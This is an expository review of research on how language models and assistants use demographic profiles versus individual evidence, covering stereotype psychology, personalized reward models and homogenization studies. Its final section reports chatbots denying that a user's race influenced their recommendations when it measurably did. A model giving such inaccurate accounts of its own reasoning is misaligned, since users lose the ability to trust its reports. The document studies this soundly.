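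An assistant that believes a group is uniform will also ask too few questions. With T at 1, it calculates that one answer would save 0.2 units, so it guesses instead of asking. This makes its mistake hard to discover, because the answers it never asks for would show how varied the group is.

Knowing the user's age reduces the assistant's error much less than asking her a question. Suppose younger adults average 5 on the scale, and the two groups are equally large and equally varied, so the gap between them is half a standard deviation. An assistant that knows nothing about a user guesses 5.5, with an expected squared error of 4.25. Learning her age reduces the error to 4. Learning her answer to one question, without her age, reduces it to about 2.06, and knowing both reduces it to 2. Her age therefore reduces the error by 0.25 before she answers and by about 0.06 afterwards.

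The choice of question matters. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a large evaluation in which 29 percent of language models' attempts to find out what a user wanted led to worse answers than not personalizing at all. Choosing well is hard because a task can have 20 to 30 relevant preferences, such as the level of detail or the use of analogies, while a given user cares about two to four of them, so most questions are about preferences that don't matter to that user.

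Their own system, CAPE, starts from patterns in other users' preferences. People who want detailed explanations often also want worked examples, so an answer about one shifts the estimate of the other. CAPE picks the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty most, updates its estimates by Bayes' rule, and repeats. After five questions it predicts the whole set of preferences, including those the questions didn't cover, and passes them to a language model that writes the reply. The replies scored 80.8 percent on matching users' preferences, against 68.5 percent for a questioning system trained by trial and error.

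CAPE also changed its next question in 39 to 62 percent of cases when two users answered the previous one differently, compared with 0 to 28 percent for the trained questioner. The users were simulated, gave brief answers and volunteered nothing. Real users might give up before the fifth question, which the match score doesn't take into account.

### What people do with evidence about a person

In 1980 Anne Locksley and colleagues reported that people relied on gender stereotypes when they knew little else about someone, but set them aside after a single clear example of how that person behaved. Psychologists had widely assumed that stereotypes would outweigh such evidence. If the example was highly diagnostic, people were right under the updating rule to give it much more weight than the stereotype.

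Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard pooled the available experiments in 1996. Rubinstein and Jussim (2025), in *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments*, give the main results as correlations. Highly diagnostic information about an individual had an average effect of .71 on people's judgments, even when they also knew the individual's group. The group had an effect of .25 when people knew nothing else. Jussim and his co-authors put the group's effect at about .10 when people also had information about the individual. Squaring these correlations shows that the individual information accounts for about 50 percent of the variation in judgments, while the group accounts for about 6 percent on its own and 1 percent alongside individual information.

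The shift from .25 to .10 is in the direction the rule requires. It does not show that people use the right weights, because the experimenters chose how informative the evidence was, and few of them had a correct answer to compare the judgments with.

People should rely more on the group when evidence about a person is less diagnostic, but one result fits this rule less well. *In search of gender bias in evaluations and trait inferences* made the evidence less diagnostic and found that gender did not influence people's evaluations any more than before. Participants may have seen little difference between men and women on the abilities in question, in which case relying more on the group average would barely change their evaluations. But participants in the same experiments still used gender stereotypes in their judgments, even though gender had little effect on their evaluations.

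### When a stereotype changes how people read the evidence

A belief about a group can influence how someone interprets an observation, although the rule treats the group average and the observations as separate. Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, tested this with 70 Princeton students, who watched a film of a nine-year-old girl called Hannah. Some saw her in a wealthy suburb and learned that her father was an attorney. Others saw her in a run-down urban neighbourhood and learned that he was a meat packer.

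Students who saw only this film, in either version, rated Hannah's ability close to her actual school grade. Others then watched a 12-minute film of her answering 25 test questions. She got some easy and some hard questions right, missed others of both kinds, and seemed sometimes attentive and sometimes distracted. These students all saw the same test, but those who believed she was wealthy rated her well above her grade, and those who believed she was poor rated her below it. Both groups cited her test performance as their reason.

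Darley and Gross concluded that people treat a stereotype as a hypothesis and then look for evidence that confirms it. An assistant that did this would make a worse error than one that only gave the group average too much weight, because further evidence would not correct it. If the group average is 6, for example, the assistant might read each message from the 68-year-old as halfway between 6 and what the message really suggests, so a message that suggests 2 would be read as 4. After nine such messages its estimate would be 4.2, instead of the 2.4 it would reach by reading them accurately, and more messages like these would never bring it below 4.

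The evidence for the Hannah result is weak, however. Two exact replications failed, according to a 2015 article by Claire Lehmann quoted on Econlib, an economics website. Both found the opposite pattern, with people using social class when they knew nothing else about the girl and disregarding it once they had seen her take the test. This is close to what Locksley's group found and to what the rule recommends. The original experiment was also small, with 70 students divided among five conditions, or about 14 in each.

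Kunda and Sherman-Williams (1993), in *Stereotypes and the construal of individuating information*, ran two experiments in which stereotypes changed people's judgments when the evidence was ambiguous. They point out that someone could ignore the stereotype when making the final judgment and still be influenced by it, because it had already shaped how they understood the evidence. An assistant runs a similar risk if it first summarizes a user's messages in light of their age and later reasons only from the summary.

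### Quick associations and plain facts

Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, tested how people respond to unambiguous evidence. They told 574 people about Jonathan and Elizabeth, one of whom was a doctor and the other a nurse. Most people judged the two equally likely to be the doctor. Some participants then learned that Jonathan was the doctor, some that Elizabeth was, and a control group learned only where the two had gone on holiday. When asked again, those who had learned who the doctor was answered correctly.

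Cao and Banaji also used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a response. Someone who associates Jonathan with doctors sorts faster when "Jonathan" and "doctor" share one. Negative scores here mean a stronger association of Jonathan than Elizabeth with being the doctor, and positive scores mean the reverse. The average was −0.43 before the facts. It moved to −0.30 in the control group, since taking the test twice brings scores closer to zero. It moved a little further, to −0.20, among people who had just learned that Elizabeth was the doctor, so on average they still associated Jonathan more strongly with being the doctor.

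A second experiment, with 808 people and a scientist and an artist called Richard and Jennifer, produced a score closer to neutral, at −0.05. In a further experiment, both characters were men, and people's quick associations matched the facts. This suggests that people can learn such facts quickly, and that gender kept the earlier scores from matching them.

In *Individuating Information Can Intensify and Reverse Implicit Stereotypes in Person Perception*, Rubinstein and Jussim dispute how general this is. They object that an occupation is itself a social category, so Cao and Banaji's participants were weighing one group against another rather than a group against evidence about a person. Their experiment used hobbies instead of occupations and divided 128 students into three groups. One group knew only the names Jamal and Luke, and leaned toward the racial stereotype that Jamal was the athletic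 one and Luke the intelligent one, with an average score of 0.21. Another group read that Jamal loved organic chemistry and chess while Luke ran half marathons, and their average score reversed to −0.24.

The conflict extends beyond these two papers. In some experiments covered by the 2025 review, a few sentences about a person reversed or eliminated the implicit stereotype, while in others they only reduced it. The topic does not explain the difference, because stereotypes about race and intelligence appear in both sets. Rubinstein and Jussim, who ran several of the experiments they review, find more agreement that evidence about a person changes what people say more than it changes their quick associations, and that it has little or no effect on whether those associations are warm or hostile. They also cite a pooled analysis in which stated and implicit measures predicted behaviour toward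 members of other groups about equally well, so the quick associations may matter outside the laboratory.

Group averages can also affect the judgments people state. In 2017, Banaji's laboratory published experiments with 5,138 people in all, some of whom read about a charity that invites guests based solely on whether they are doctors or nurses. Doctors are likely to be invited and nurses are not. Because more doctors are men, a man is more likely to be invited when a guest's profession is unknown, but gender is irrelevant once the profession is known. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7, people rated a male doctor's chances at 6.18 and a female doctor's at 4.36, and a female nurse's at 5.58 and a male nurse's at 3.70.

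The high score for the female nurse is strange, since nurses were unlikely to be invited. Some participants may have been judging how well each person fitted the stereotype rather than the chance of an invitation. The researchers got the same result when they checked that people had understood the story. They then removed the statements about what most men and women do and the statement that more men would be invited, and described each guest as a distinct individual. No single change was enough, but with all three, participants rated the male and female doctors 5.76 and 5.51, and the male and female nurses 4.46 and 4.61.

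These gaps of nearly 2 points are hard to reconcile with the tiny effect of stereotypes in Kunda and Thagard's review. The wording probably explains part of the conflict, because mentioning the group difference in the original story made it seem relevant. Putting "the user is 68" in front of every request might have a similar effect on a language model. A developer can test for this by sending the same question with the same description of thirty years of database work, and changing only the age.

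### Reward models that learn from a user's choices

Developers can build the updating into a reward model, the part of some assistants that scores candidate answers. A common design shares several scoring functions across users, each for a quality such as brevity or formality, and gives each user their own weights. When a user picks one answer over another, the choice is evidence about that user's weights. These systems still need starting weights for someone who has made few choices, but those don't have to come from age or gender.

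*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts every user from the same weights. Training picks starting weights that can quickly be adjusted to suit many different people, using a few choices from each, and gives extra emphasis to users who are hard to predict. The method produces a single set of weights for each user, with no measure of how uncertain those weights are.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, initially give each quality the same expected weight, then use Bayes' rule to update a distribution over possible weights. They blend specialized models in proportion to the average weights. After 100 choices, simulated users preferred the blend to an equal mixture in 92 percent of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77 percent for image captions and 64 percent for stories. The method also tracks the remaining uncertainty about the weights.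 A choice between two answers that differ only in length gives no direct evidence about tone, so the number of choices alone does not determine how certain the estimate should be.

Starting from a profile instead has had mixed results. Arcanjo and colleagues tested their language model's starting estimates on seven sets of real survey answers and travel records, with and without facts about the user. Before any choices had been observed, these facts raised accuracy by 7 to 15 points on three datasets and lowered it by 1 to 4 points on the other four. The facts included details beyond demographics, such as whether someone held a driving licence or what beer they usually drank. On three datasets, a single observed choice erased the accuracy advantage over a starting estimate that contained no information. Arcanjo and colleagues conclude that most of the value came from the model's knowledge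 of the task, such as what travellers in general will pay to save time.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe a reward model that estimates both what a user prefers and how sure it can be, from as little as one choice. It works as follows:

1. For each choice, a language model turns the chosen and the rejected answer into lists of numbers. A small network converts these into a guess about the user's position in a space of preferences, along with a variance for that guess.
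2. The system combines the guesses, weighting each by its precision. If a clear choice points to 2 with a variance of 1, and a vague one points to 6 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 2.8 and its variance is 0.8. This is the same arithmetic that gave 2.8 for the 68-year-old after four messages, with the vague choice in the place of the group average.
3. It compares the result with 8 or 12 preference styles learned from many users, such as "conversational and natural" or "empathetic and principled". The closer a style is to the user's estimate, in both position and spread, the more weight it gets.
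4. Each style has its own scoring function, and a candidate answer's score for this user is the weighted average of those scores.
5. When the weighted styles disagree about which of two answers is better, the system moves its prediction toward 50 percent. A predicted 88 percent chance that the user prefers the first answer, for example, falls to 78 percent if the variance of the score difference is 4.

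One user with three consistent choices therefore got a less certain estimate than another with 19. A user whose ten choices were spread over five styles also got a less certain estimate than one whose ten choices covered only two styles.

The starting estimate is an equal mixture of the learned styles. It is the same for every user and contains no age, gender or occupation. During training, it keeps estimates of users close to patterns found among real people. For a new user, step 2 combines only that user's own choices, so there is no separate term for the group average, as there is in the updating rule, that could outweigh them. Other people's preferences still influence the estimate through the styles and the trained network.

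Lee and colleagues tested the system on 623 people who were not in its training data. These people had scored answers from several language models, and each supplied about ten choices. The system predicted which answer they would prefer 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for a reward model that made the same predictions for everyone. On simulated users with very different tastes, the figures were 95.1 and 90.5 percent. The gain in accuracy for real people was small, but the system's confidence matched its accuracy much better. The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often it was right fell by 68 percent.

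## What a demographic profile tells an assistant about one user

Some reward models that learn from a user's choices start without age, gender or occupation, so they lose any information those attributes carry about a new user. Researchers can measure how much a profile helps by asking a language model to predict how a real person answered a question, with and without that person's profile in the prompt. In most of these tests, the profile adds between 0 and 8 points of accuracy when the model has little other information about the person. It adds almost nothing once the model has information about the person's opinions or behavior.

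### Predictions with and without a profile

Demographic prompting tells a language model to answer as a person of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation. In an early large study, *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested the technique on 17 models, which classified texts from seven collections, for example by how toxic a comment was. Accuracy rose by up to 8 points, but the results depended heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. In extreme cases the profiles changed more than 80 percent of a model's answers, but there was no text on which every model changed its answer.

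For five of the seven collections, the researchers didn't know who had rated the texts, so they borrowed profiles from another dataset. Any gain on those five must have come from something other than the raters' demographics, such as the majority vote the researchers took over the answers for five profiles. For the other two, they had the raters' real profiles and could ask a model to predict how a particular person had rated a text. With the profile, InstructGPT improved from 43 to 44 percent on toxicity and from 34 to 37 percent on sentiment. Another model, OPT-IML, improved by 3 points on toxicity and 4 on sentiment.

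Even when a prompt with demographics outperforms one without them, the gain can make demographics look more useful than they are. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that several studies reporting such gains did not test against a model that could identify each rater and so learn that rater's habits. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier work in which individual raters often differed from one another more than demographic groups did.

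*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) compares demographic profiles with evidence about the person. The researchers used the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 70 countries about subjects such as religion, migration and trust, and turned each answer into a statement such as "I don't believe in life after death". GPT-4o then had to pick the statements that each of 800 people had chosen, in one version from coarse options that merged similar answers and in the other from fine options that kept them separate.

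| Basis for the prediction | Correct, coarse options | Correct, fine options |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 55% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, knowing only demographics | 60% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, knowing 200 of the person's other answers | 63% | 36% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65% | 49% |
| Most common answer among people with the most similar answers | 74% | 59% |

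Demographics alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 5.5 points on the coarse options, about as much as 50 of the person's own answers did. Adding demographics to those answers made no statistically significant difference. On the fine options, demographics raised accuracy by almost 8 points and were more useful than 200 of the person's answers.

The gain from demographics is less impressive when compared with the fifth row of the table. A rule that ignored the person and always chose the world's most common answer beat GPT-4o in every condition. GPT-4o without a profile was therefore poor at predicting how people in general answer the survey, and a profile may have helped partly by prompting it to answer like a survey respondent.

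Demographics did not measurably help a language model predict where people would go next. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) linked the phone locations of residents of Shenzhen, China, to records of their age, gender, occupation and income. For each of 1,000 residents, the model ranked 100 places by how likely the person was to go there next. Its first choice was right 18.5 percent of the time when it had six earlier days of the person's movements, compared with 5.6 percent when it had only the current day's movements. Adding the four attributes changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +0.5 percentage points, depending on how much history the model had, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

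The researchers also tested the model with another person's attributes. Among 800 residents, accuracy was 19.8 percent with no attributes, 20.4 percent with their own and 15.0 percent with someone else's. So the model used the attributes, but residents' own barely helped, while someone else's lowered accuracy by about 5 points. This is possibly because a resident's own attributes mostly repeated what their movements already showed, while someone else's contradicted it. But attributes did not help even when the model was given only the person's current location, although accuracy was then so close to chance that a small benefit would have been hard to see.

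A conventional predictor trained for the same task did equally well with right and wrong attributes, which suggests that the attributes contained little useful information. The size of these effects may also depend on the test. The model tended to rank nearby places first, but the researchers picked the 99 wrong places on each list from those nearest to the person, so the true destination was the farthest place on 62 percent of the lists.

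### When a profile helps

The same attributes can be useless in one task and useful in another. In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the World Values Survey answers of 480 people in 12 countries into written portraits. The model then filled in the survey again as each person. It reproduced 90.78 percent of the answers with demographics in the portrait and 90.54 percent without them. The small difference is unsurprising because the portrait already summarized the answers the model was asked to give.

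In a harder version, the researchers removed everything about one subject, such as migration, and had the model infer those answers from the rest of the portrait. Also leaving out demographics lowered accuracy from 57.4 to 54.8 percent. The true loss may be larger, because the rest of the portrait could reveal the person's country. When asked to infer the missing demographics, the model identified the country of every German.

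Profiles also slightly help reward models predict which of two answers a user prefers. Several studies use PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves and rated chatbot answers. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Llama model picked the preferred answer 52.0 percent of the time with no information about the user, 53.0 percent with demographics and 56.2 percent with the user's earlier choices. OpenAI's o3, tested on part of the data, rose from 62.4 to 63.3 percent with demographics and to 64.2 percent with the user's own description of how an assistant should answer. The gains from demographics are not much larger than the statistical uncertainty in such tests. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), a larger Llama model scored 3.87 points higher with a user's past interactions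 than with demographics.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 PRISM contributors back after two years to chat with four models without knowing which was which. One model had no personalization, one had a profile of the user in its prompt, one had extra training on everyone's ratings together, and one had extra training on ratings linked to each user. After one reply, participants preferred the model with the profile 17.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent for the model with no personalization. The model trained on everyone's ratings got 28.5 percent and the one trained on ratings linked to each user got 31.8 percent, so most of the advantage of extra training came from learning what people in general like.

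Most of the penalty for using a profile came from reply length. The model wrote shorter replies when it had a profile, and participants preferred longer ones, so the result doesn't show that the profile made the advice worse. On average, participants rated conversations 52 out of 100 when their profile contained only demographics and 59 when it also summarized their preferences.

Even when demographics carry information, other facts about the person usually carry more. *PHORECAST* (Qadri, Nhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on the reactions of about 1,100 Americans to public health posters. Random guesses would come within two points of a person's rating on a nine-point scale about 66 percent of the time. The model did so 74.9 percent of the time when given only the person's demographics, an improvement of only about nine percentage points. It reached 77.7 percent with only their personality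 and 78.1 percent with both. The person's opinions on the topic before they saw the poster gave 80.1 percent, and their other reactions to the same poster gave over 95 percent.

As the updating formula implies, a profile helps most when the model has little other evidence and the groups differ greatly on the question. Countries differ widely in religious belief, for example, while age and gender are probably weak predictors of which chatbot reply someone will like. A profile can also help a model that interprets better evidence poorly. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, improved significantly with demographics even when it had the person's own answers, and Jiang and her co-authors suggest that it had trouble interpreting those answers.

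### Answers that move toward the group's centre

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a profile improves a model's average accuracy by making it treat members of the same group alike. In the study, seven models answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey for each of 1,000 survey respondents, under three conditions. In the first, the model received no information about the respondent. In the second, it received a profile with facts such as age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it received a conversation in which a simulated user with that profile asked a chatbot for career or investment advice.

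The researchers measured alignment as the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over all 1,000 people. To measure homogenization, they defined the centre of each demographic group as its median human answer to each question. They then counted the users for whom the model's answers were closer to this centre than the user's own answers were. If the model's answers came from a randomly chosen member of the same group, this would happen for about half of users. The researchers therefore use 50 percent as a human baseline and treat a higher rate as systematic stereotyping.

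| Model | Alignment, nothing known | Alignment, profile | Alignment, conversation | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 80% | 40% |
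| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83% | 72% |

The conversation columns average the results for career and investment advice. Profiles raised alignment in five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27. In those five, 55 to 83 percent of users got answers closer to their group's centre than their own answers were. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had higher alignment with profiles and a higher rate of homogenization.

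Zhong and colleagues checked whether the groups mattered by shuffling people's group labels 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. In the five models that gained from profiles, the real groups gave a higher rate than the shuffled ones for all six attributes tested. The researchers conclude that the gains come from pulling answers toward group centres, not from modelling individuals.

A model can get a high alignment score without distinguishing between individuals. The 55 questions have different scales and different typical answers, so a model can score well just by knowing which answers are common. Without profiles, Qwen2.5 7B gave everyone the same answers and still scored 0.599, close to the highest score any model reached with profiles.

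The two prompts also had different instructions. The model had to answer from its own "general perspective" when it had no profile, but reflect the user's situation when it had one. Part of Llama 3.1 70B's jump from 0.336 to 0.605 could therefore come from answering on behalf of a person instead of giving its own view. Giving the model another person's profile, as in the Shenzhen study, would have separated this effect from that of the profile's content.

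### The best guess from a group label

Homogenization alone is not evidence of error, because the most accurate prediction from a group label is also the most homogenized one. Suppose a model knows only which group a user belongs to. The group's answers to a question have mean m and variance T, and the model guesses c for the user. Its expected squared error is

T + (c − m)²

The model can't reduce T, which comes from the differences between members. It can only choose c, and the error is smallest when c equals m. If the aim is to minimize the average distance instead of the squared distance, the best guess is the median. Either way, the best predictor gives every member the same answer, at the group's centre. Anyone whose own answer differs at all from the centre then counts as homogenized, and with 55 questions that is practically everyone.

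For example, suppose five people in a group answer 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If the model guesses 6 for all of them, its average squared error is 8. If it instead copies the answer of a randomly chosen member each time, it preserves the group's variety, but its average squared error rises to 16. The human baseline of 50 percent corresponds to this second method.

A model's best predictions vary less than people's real answers, and more information about each person reduces this compression but doesn't remove it. Suppose the information explains a share r of the variance T within the group. The best predictions then have a variance of rT, and the model can't predict the remaining (1 − r)T. If r is 25 percent, the predictions should have half the standard deviation of the real answers, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. A model whose predictions varied as much as real answers, despite incomplete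 information, would be adding differences that the information doesn't support.

The homogenization rate can be high even for an excellent predictor. If the 55 answers were unrelated and followed bell curves, a model that explained 90 percent of the variance in each would still place about 89 percent of users closer to the centre than their own answers do. Real survey answers are related, which would lower this figure, but the best predictor's rate would stay above 50 percent as long as it left any variation unexplained.

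By this standard, GPT-5.1's answers may vary too much. Within demographic groups, their standard deviation was 55 percent of that of the human answers, which makes their variance about 31 percent of the human variance. That much variety would be right only if the profile explained 31 percent of the variance within the group. Demographic attributes usually explain much less of people's opinions. For example, political views explained 1.5 percent of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks. QwQ 32B's answers varied slightly more than the human ones, although it too was given only the profile.

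Zhong and his colleagues are right that the models did not model individuals, but the profiles contained only group labels, so the models had no individual information to use. The test with shuffled labels shows that the models' answers depended on the attributes, as a good predictor's would. The rates may be higher in larger models because those models are better at predicting from labels. If an assistant knows only that a user is 68 and picks the level of detail that suits the average 68-year-old, it is homogenizing without making a statistical mistake.

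### Signs that the model is making a mistake

A drop in accuracy when the model receives a correct profile is better evidence of error. A good predictor can always ignore a profile, so true information should not make it worse on average. Qwen2.5 7B's alignment fell from 0.599 to 0.550 with profiles, and it still placed 69 percent of users nearer the centre than they belonged. Zhong and his co-authors cite this as evidence that homogenization isn't just a by-product of seeking accuracy. The drop does show that this model used the profiles badly, though the change of instructions may have contributed. Llama 3.1 8B also got slightly worse with profiles, but its homogenization rate was only 28 percent, so a model can use profiles badly without moving most users toward the centre.

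Exaggerated differences between groups are another sign. Someone who guessed each group's true centre would reproduce the real gaps between groups exactly. Given profiles, Qwen2.5 7B produced gaps 1.4 times as large as the real ones. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B exaggerated by a similar amount, and QwQ 32B's gaps were 1.8 times the real size. Requiring a single answer for each person probably inflated these figures, as it did in earlier comparisons with survey data.

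GPT-5.1 homogenized 81 percent of users, but it became slightly more accurate with profiles, and its gaps between groups were 0.95 times the real ones. A competent predictor with only group labels would behave roughly this way. DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same homogenization rate but exaggerated the differences between groups by 40 percent, so we can't tell a reasonable guess from a caricature by the rate alone.

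A model also makes a mistake when it fails to use evidence it has about the person. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o had 200 of each person's answers but got only 63 percent of the coarse options right, while simply looking up people with similar answers got 74 percent. The lookup method had access to about 92,000 other respondents, but a small Llama model trained on far fewer people did slightly better than the lookup. The person's answers therefore contained information about their other values that GPT-4o failed to extract.

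The Shenzhen test shows something closer to stereotyping in the ordinary sense. The model had a record of where each person had been, yet replacing their attributes with a stranger's made its predictions worse, so the label was leading it away from better evidence. It also used that evidence poorly. When the person's next destination was a place they had been before, picking the place they had visited most was right 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the language model.

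### Conversations and value statements

Conversations appear to reduce homogenization. When the models were given a conversation instead of a profile, the average rate across all seven fell from 66 to 44 percent, and five were below the 50 percent baseline. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short label makes a model retrieve a group prototype, while a conversation provides the same facts along with evidence about the individual.

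The models mostly predicted people's values worse after reading the conversations, which counts against that interpretation. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate fell from 81 to 32 percent, but its alignment also fell, from 0.613 to 0.557, which is lower than with no information about the person. Four of the seven models had lower alignment with a conversation than with no information. An answer can be far from the group's centre without being any closer to the person, and a model that answered at random would also score low on homogenization.

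The conversations could not help much because GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the demographic profile. In one conversation, a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia asks which short courses would raise his pay fastest. The real man's age, job and education come from the survey, but GPT-5 made up his interest in bookkeeping certificates. Invented details like this can't reveal what he thinks about religion or immigration, so the conversations contained no information about his values that was specific to him.

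The effect of conversation length also varied by model. In a test with 200 users, GPT-5.1's rate was 81 percent with the profile, 85 percent after one turn of the career conversation, 81 percent after three and 24 percent after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more gradually, from 79 to 37 percent, and Qwen2.5 72B's fell only from 84 to 73 percent. If GPT-5.1 had been building a picture of the person, its rate would probably have changed gradually, but it fell 57 points between the third and fifth turns.

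Another test used 80 real conversations from PRISM instead of invented users. Three of the four models gave answers farther from the group's centre when given a person's conversation than when given a profile. The number of demographic words in a conversation was not significantly related to this distance, so the amount of demographic information probably doesn't explain the difference. But the test measured only distance from the group's centre, not whether the answers moved closer to the person's real views. Measuring that would require people's own survey answers as well as their conversations.

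In a preliminary test, the researchers added short statements about the person's actual values, such as "this user strongly values family", to the profile given to GPT-5.1. The statements were based on the person's survey answers. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 percent. The researchers suggest that the statements acted as further clues to the person's demographic group. This would be worrying for assistants with memory, since a saved list of what a user cares about might make answers more stereotyped.

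The increase could also be harmless. Even a very good predictor with partial information would have a high homogenization rate, and the statements may have corrected answers that had been far from both the group's centre and the person. GPT-5.1's answers should be much closer to the person's if it used the statements well, but no closer if it treated them as group clues. The researchers report only the homogenization rate, so the test can't show which happened. They present it as a single-model demonstration of a possible risk and note that the statements were correlated with demographics from the start.

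### Flattening the variety within a group

Whether compressed answers are a mistake depends on the model's task. If it has to make one guess about each person, its guesses should vary less than people do. If it has to portray a population, for example by playing a thousand different users, its answers should vary as much as theirs. If five people would answer 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and the model can't tell them apart, 6 is the best guess for each person, but five sixes would misrepresent the group.

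Language models often produce too little variety when they simulate people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat their experiment in the role of each participant. They gave it the participant's demographics and what the participant had written about their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. The simulated users were still far more homogeneous than the real ones and brought up different topics. When Qadri and colleagues asked an untrained Llama model to write people's reactions to health posters, about 80 percent of its responses used phrases such as "I'm not sure". Real participants' reactions to the same picture ranged from personal worry to calls for others to act.

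Models sometimes overstate the differences within a group, as they did for ideological groups in the study that asked for whole distributions of opinion on a political survey. The format of the request probably matters, because asking for a distribution emphasizes variety, while asking a model to play one conservative or one pensioner invites a typical example. An assistant that needs to know how much 68-year-olds differ should therefore not estimate this by imagining several of them one at a time, because they would probably be too similar.

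Flattening also makes it harder to test personalization. Because real users are slow and expensive to recruit, researchers used simulated ones to test several of the systems that learn from a user's choices. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the four models in the same order overall as the real participants. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were simulating only 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The participants' own ratings matched their stated favourite 69 percent of the time. Such simulations could help a developer learn which model people like best on average, but would reveal little about whether it suits a particular user.

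## Using attributes the user did not state or the request does not need

Tests of demographic profiles usually give a model true facts about a person and tell it to use them. In real conversations, the user often hasn't stated the attribute, or the request doesn't need it. For example, a 68-year-old may mention her grandson while asking about her photos, so the assistant has to guess her age. Or the assistant may have saved her age when she asks about train times. Language models change their answers in both situations, sometimes in ways that contradict what users have said about themselves, but the size of the change depends heavily on the kind of cue.

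### Stated, requested and relevant

Before using an attribute, an assistant can check whether the user stated it, whether they asked the assistant to use it, and whether it is relevant to the task. Any of these can be true without the others. Someone who wrote "I'm 68" some weeks ago stated her age but did not ask for advice suited to it. A man with coeliac disease who asks for a week of recipes may not mention his diagnosis again, but it is clearly relevant, and he would be annoyed if the assistant ignored it.

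Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, give the example of a high school student who asks a chatbot which universities to consider. If she says she is Black, or instead mentions volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities in large cities, the chatbot's suggestions reflect her race, for example by including historically Black colleges. If she gives no sign of her race, it suggests prestigious universities that historically admitted mostly white students.

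| What the student adds | Did she state her race? | Did she ask the assistant to use it? | Does it bear on the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep in mind, I am Black" | Yes | In effect, yes | For some students |
| The name of a volunteer group | No | No | Only if the guess is right, and then for some students |
| Nothing | No | No | The assistant can't tell |

People usually mention a fact because they think it matters, so a student who brings up her race while asking about universities probably wants the assistant to consider it. If she mentions only a volunteer group, the assistant has no such reason to consider her race. She may have named the group to show what her application will look like, and people of any race can volunteer there. Even if the assistant guessed her race correctly, it would not know whether she wants to attend a historically Black college.

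### What the models recommended

To test this, Kantharuban and colleagues generated about 120,000 requests for recommendations of universities or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and sent them to seven chatbots from 2024. Some requests stated that the user was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Others contained only an indirect cue, either a dialect feature or something the chatbots had associated with one group, such as a sport. The rest had no sign of race.

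The researchers scored each answer by averaging the percentage of people of the user's race across the recommended places. If a chatbot suggests three universities whose students are 5, 10 and 60 percent Black, the score for a Black user is 25 percent. The score measures how much race changed the recommendations, but it doesn't measure whether they suited the user.

Stating a race strongly changed the recommendations for every group except White users. Mentioning an activity or organization associated with a race changed them less, but consistently. Dialect had a minimal effect that was only sometimes statistically significant.

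The researchers then had the user ask, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods the chatbot suggested to Black users, grouped by its answer to that question, and in the neighbourhoods it suggested when the request had no sign of race.

| Model | Said race mattered | Did not say so | No sign of race |
|---|---|---|---|
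| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |

When these chatbots denied that race had mattered, the places they suggested still had a share of Black residents 3 to 7 percentage points higher than places suggested without any sign of race. The denials were therefore wrong as a group, though any single one may have been correct. The pattern held for most combinations of model, task and non-White group, though GPT-4o mini's university suggestions for Black users were the same in both cases. When race appeared only through indirect cues, the chatbots acknowledged its influence at most 7.7 percent of the time. A chatbot answers a question about what influenced its list by generating more text, which may not reflect how it made the list. So asking is a poor way for the student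 to find out whether the volunteer group affected her results.

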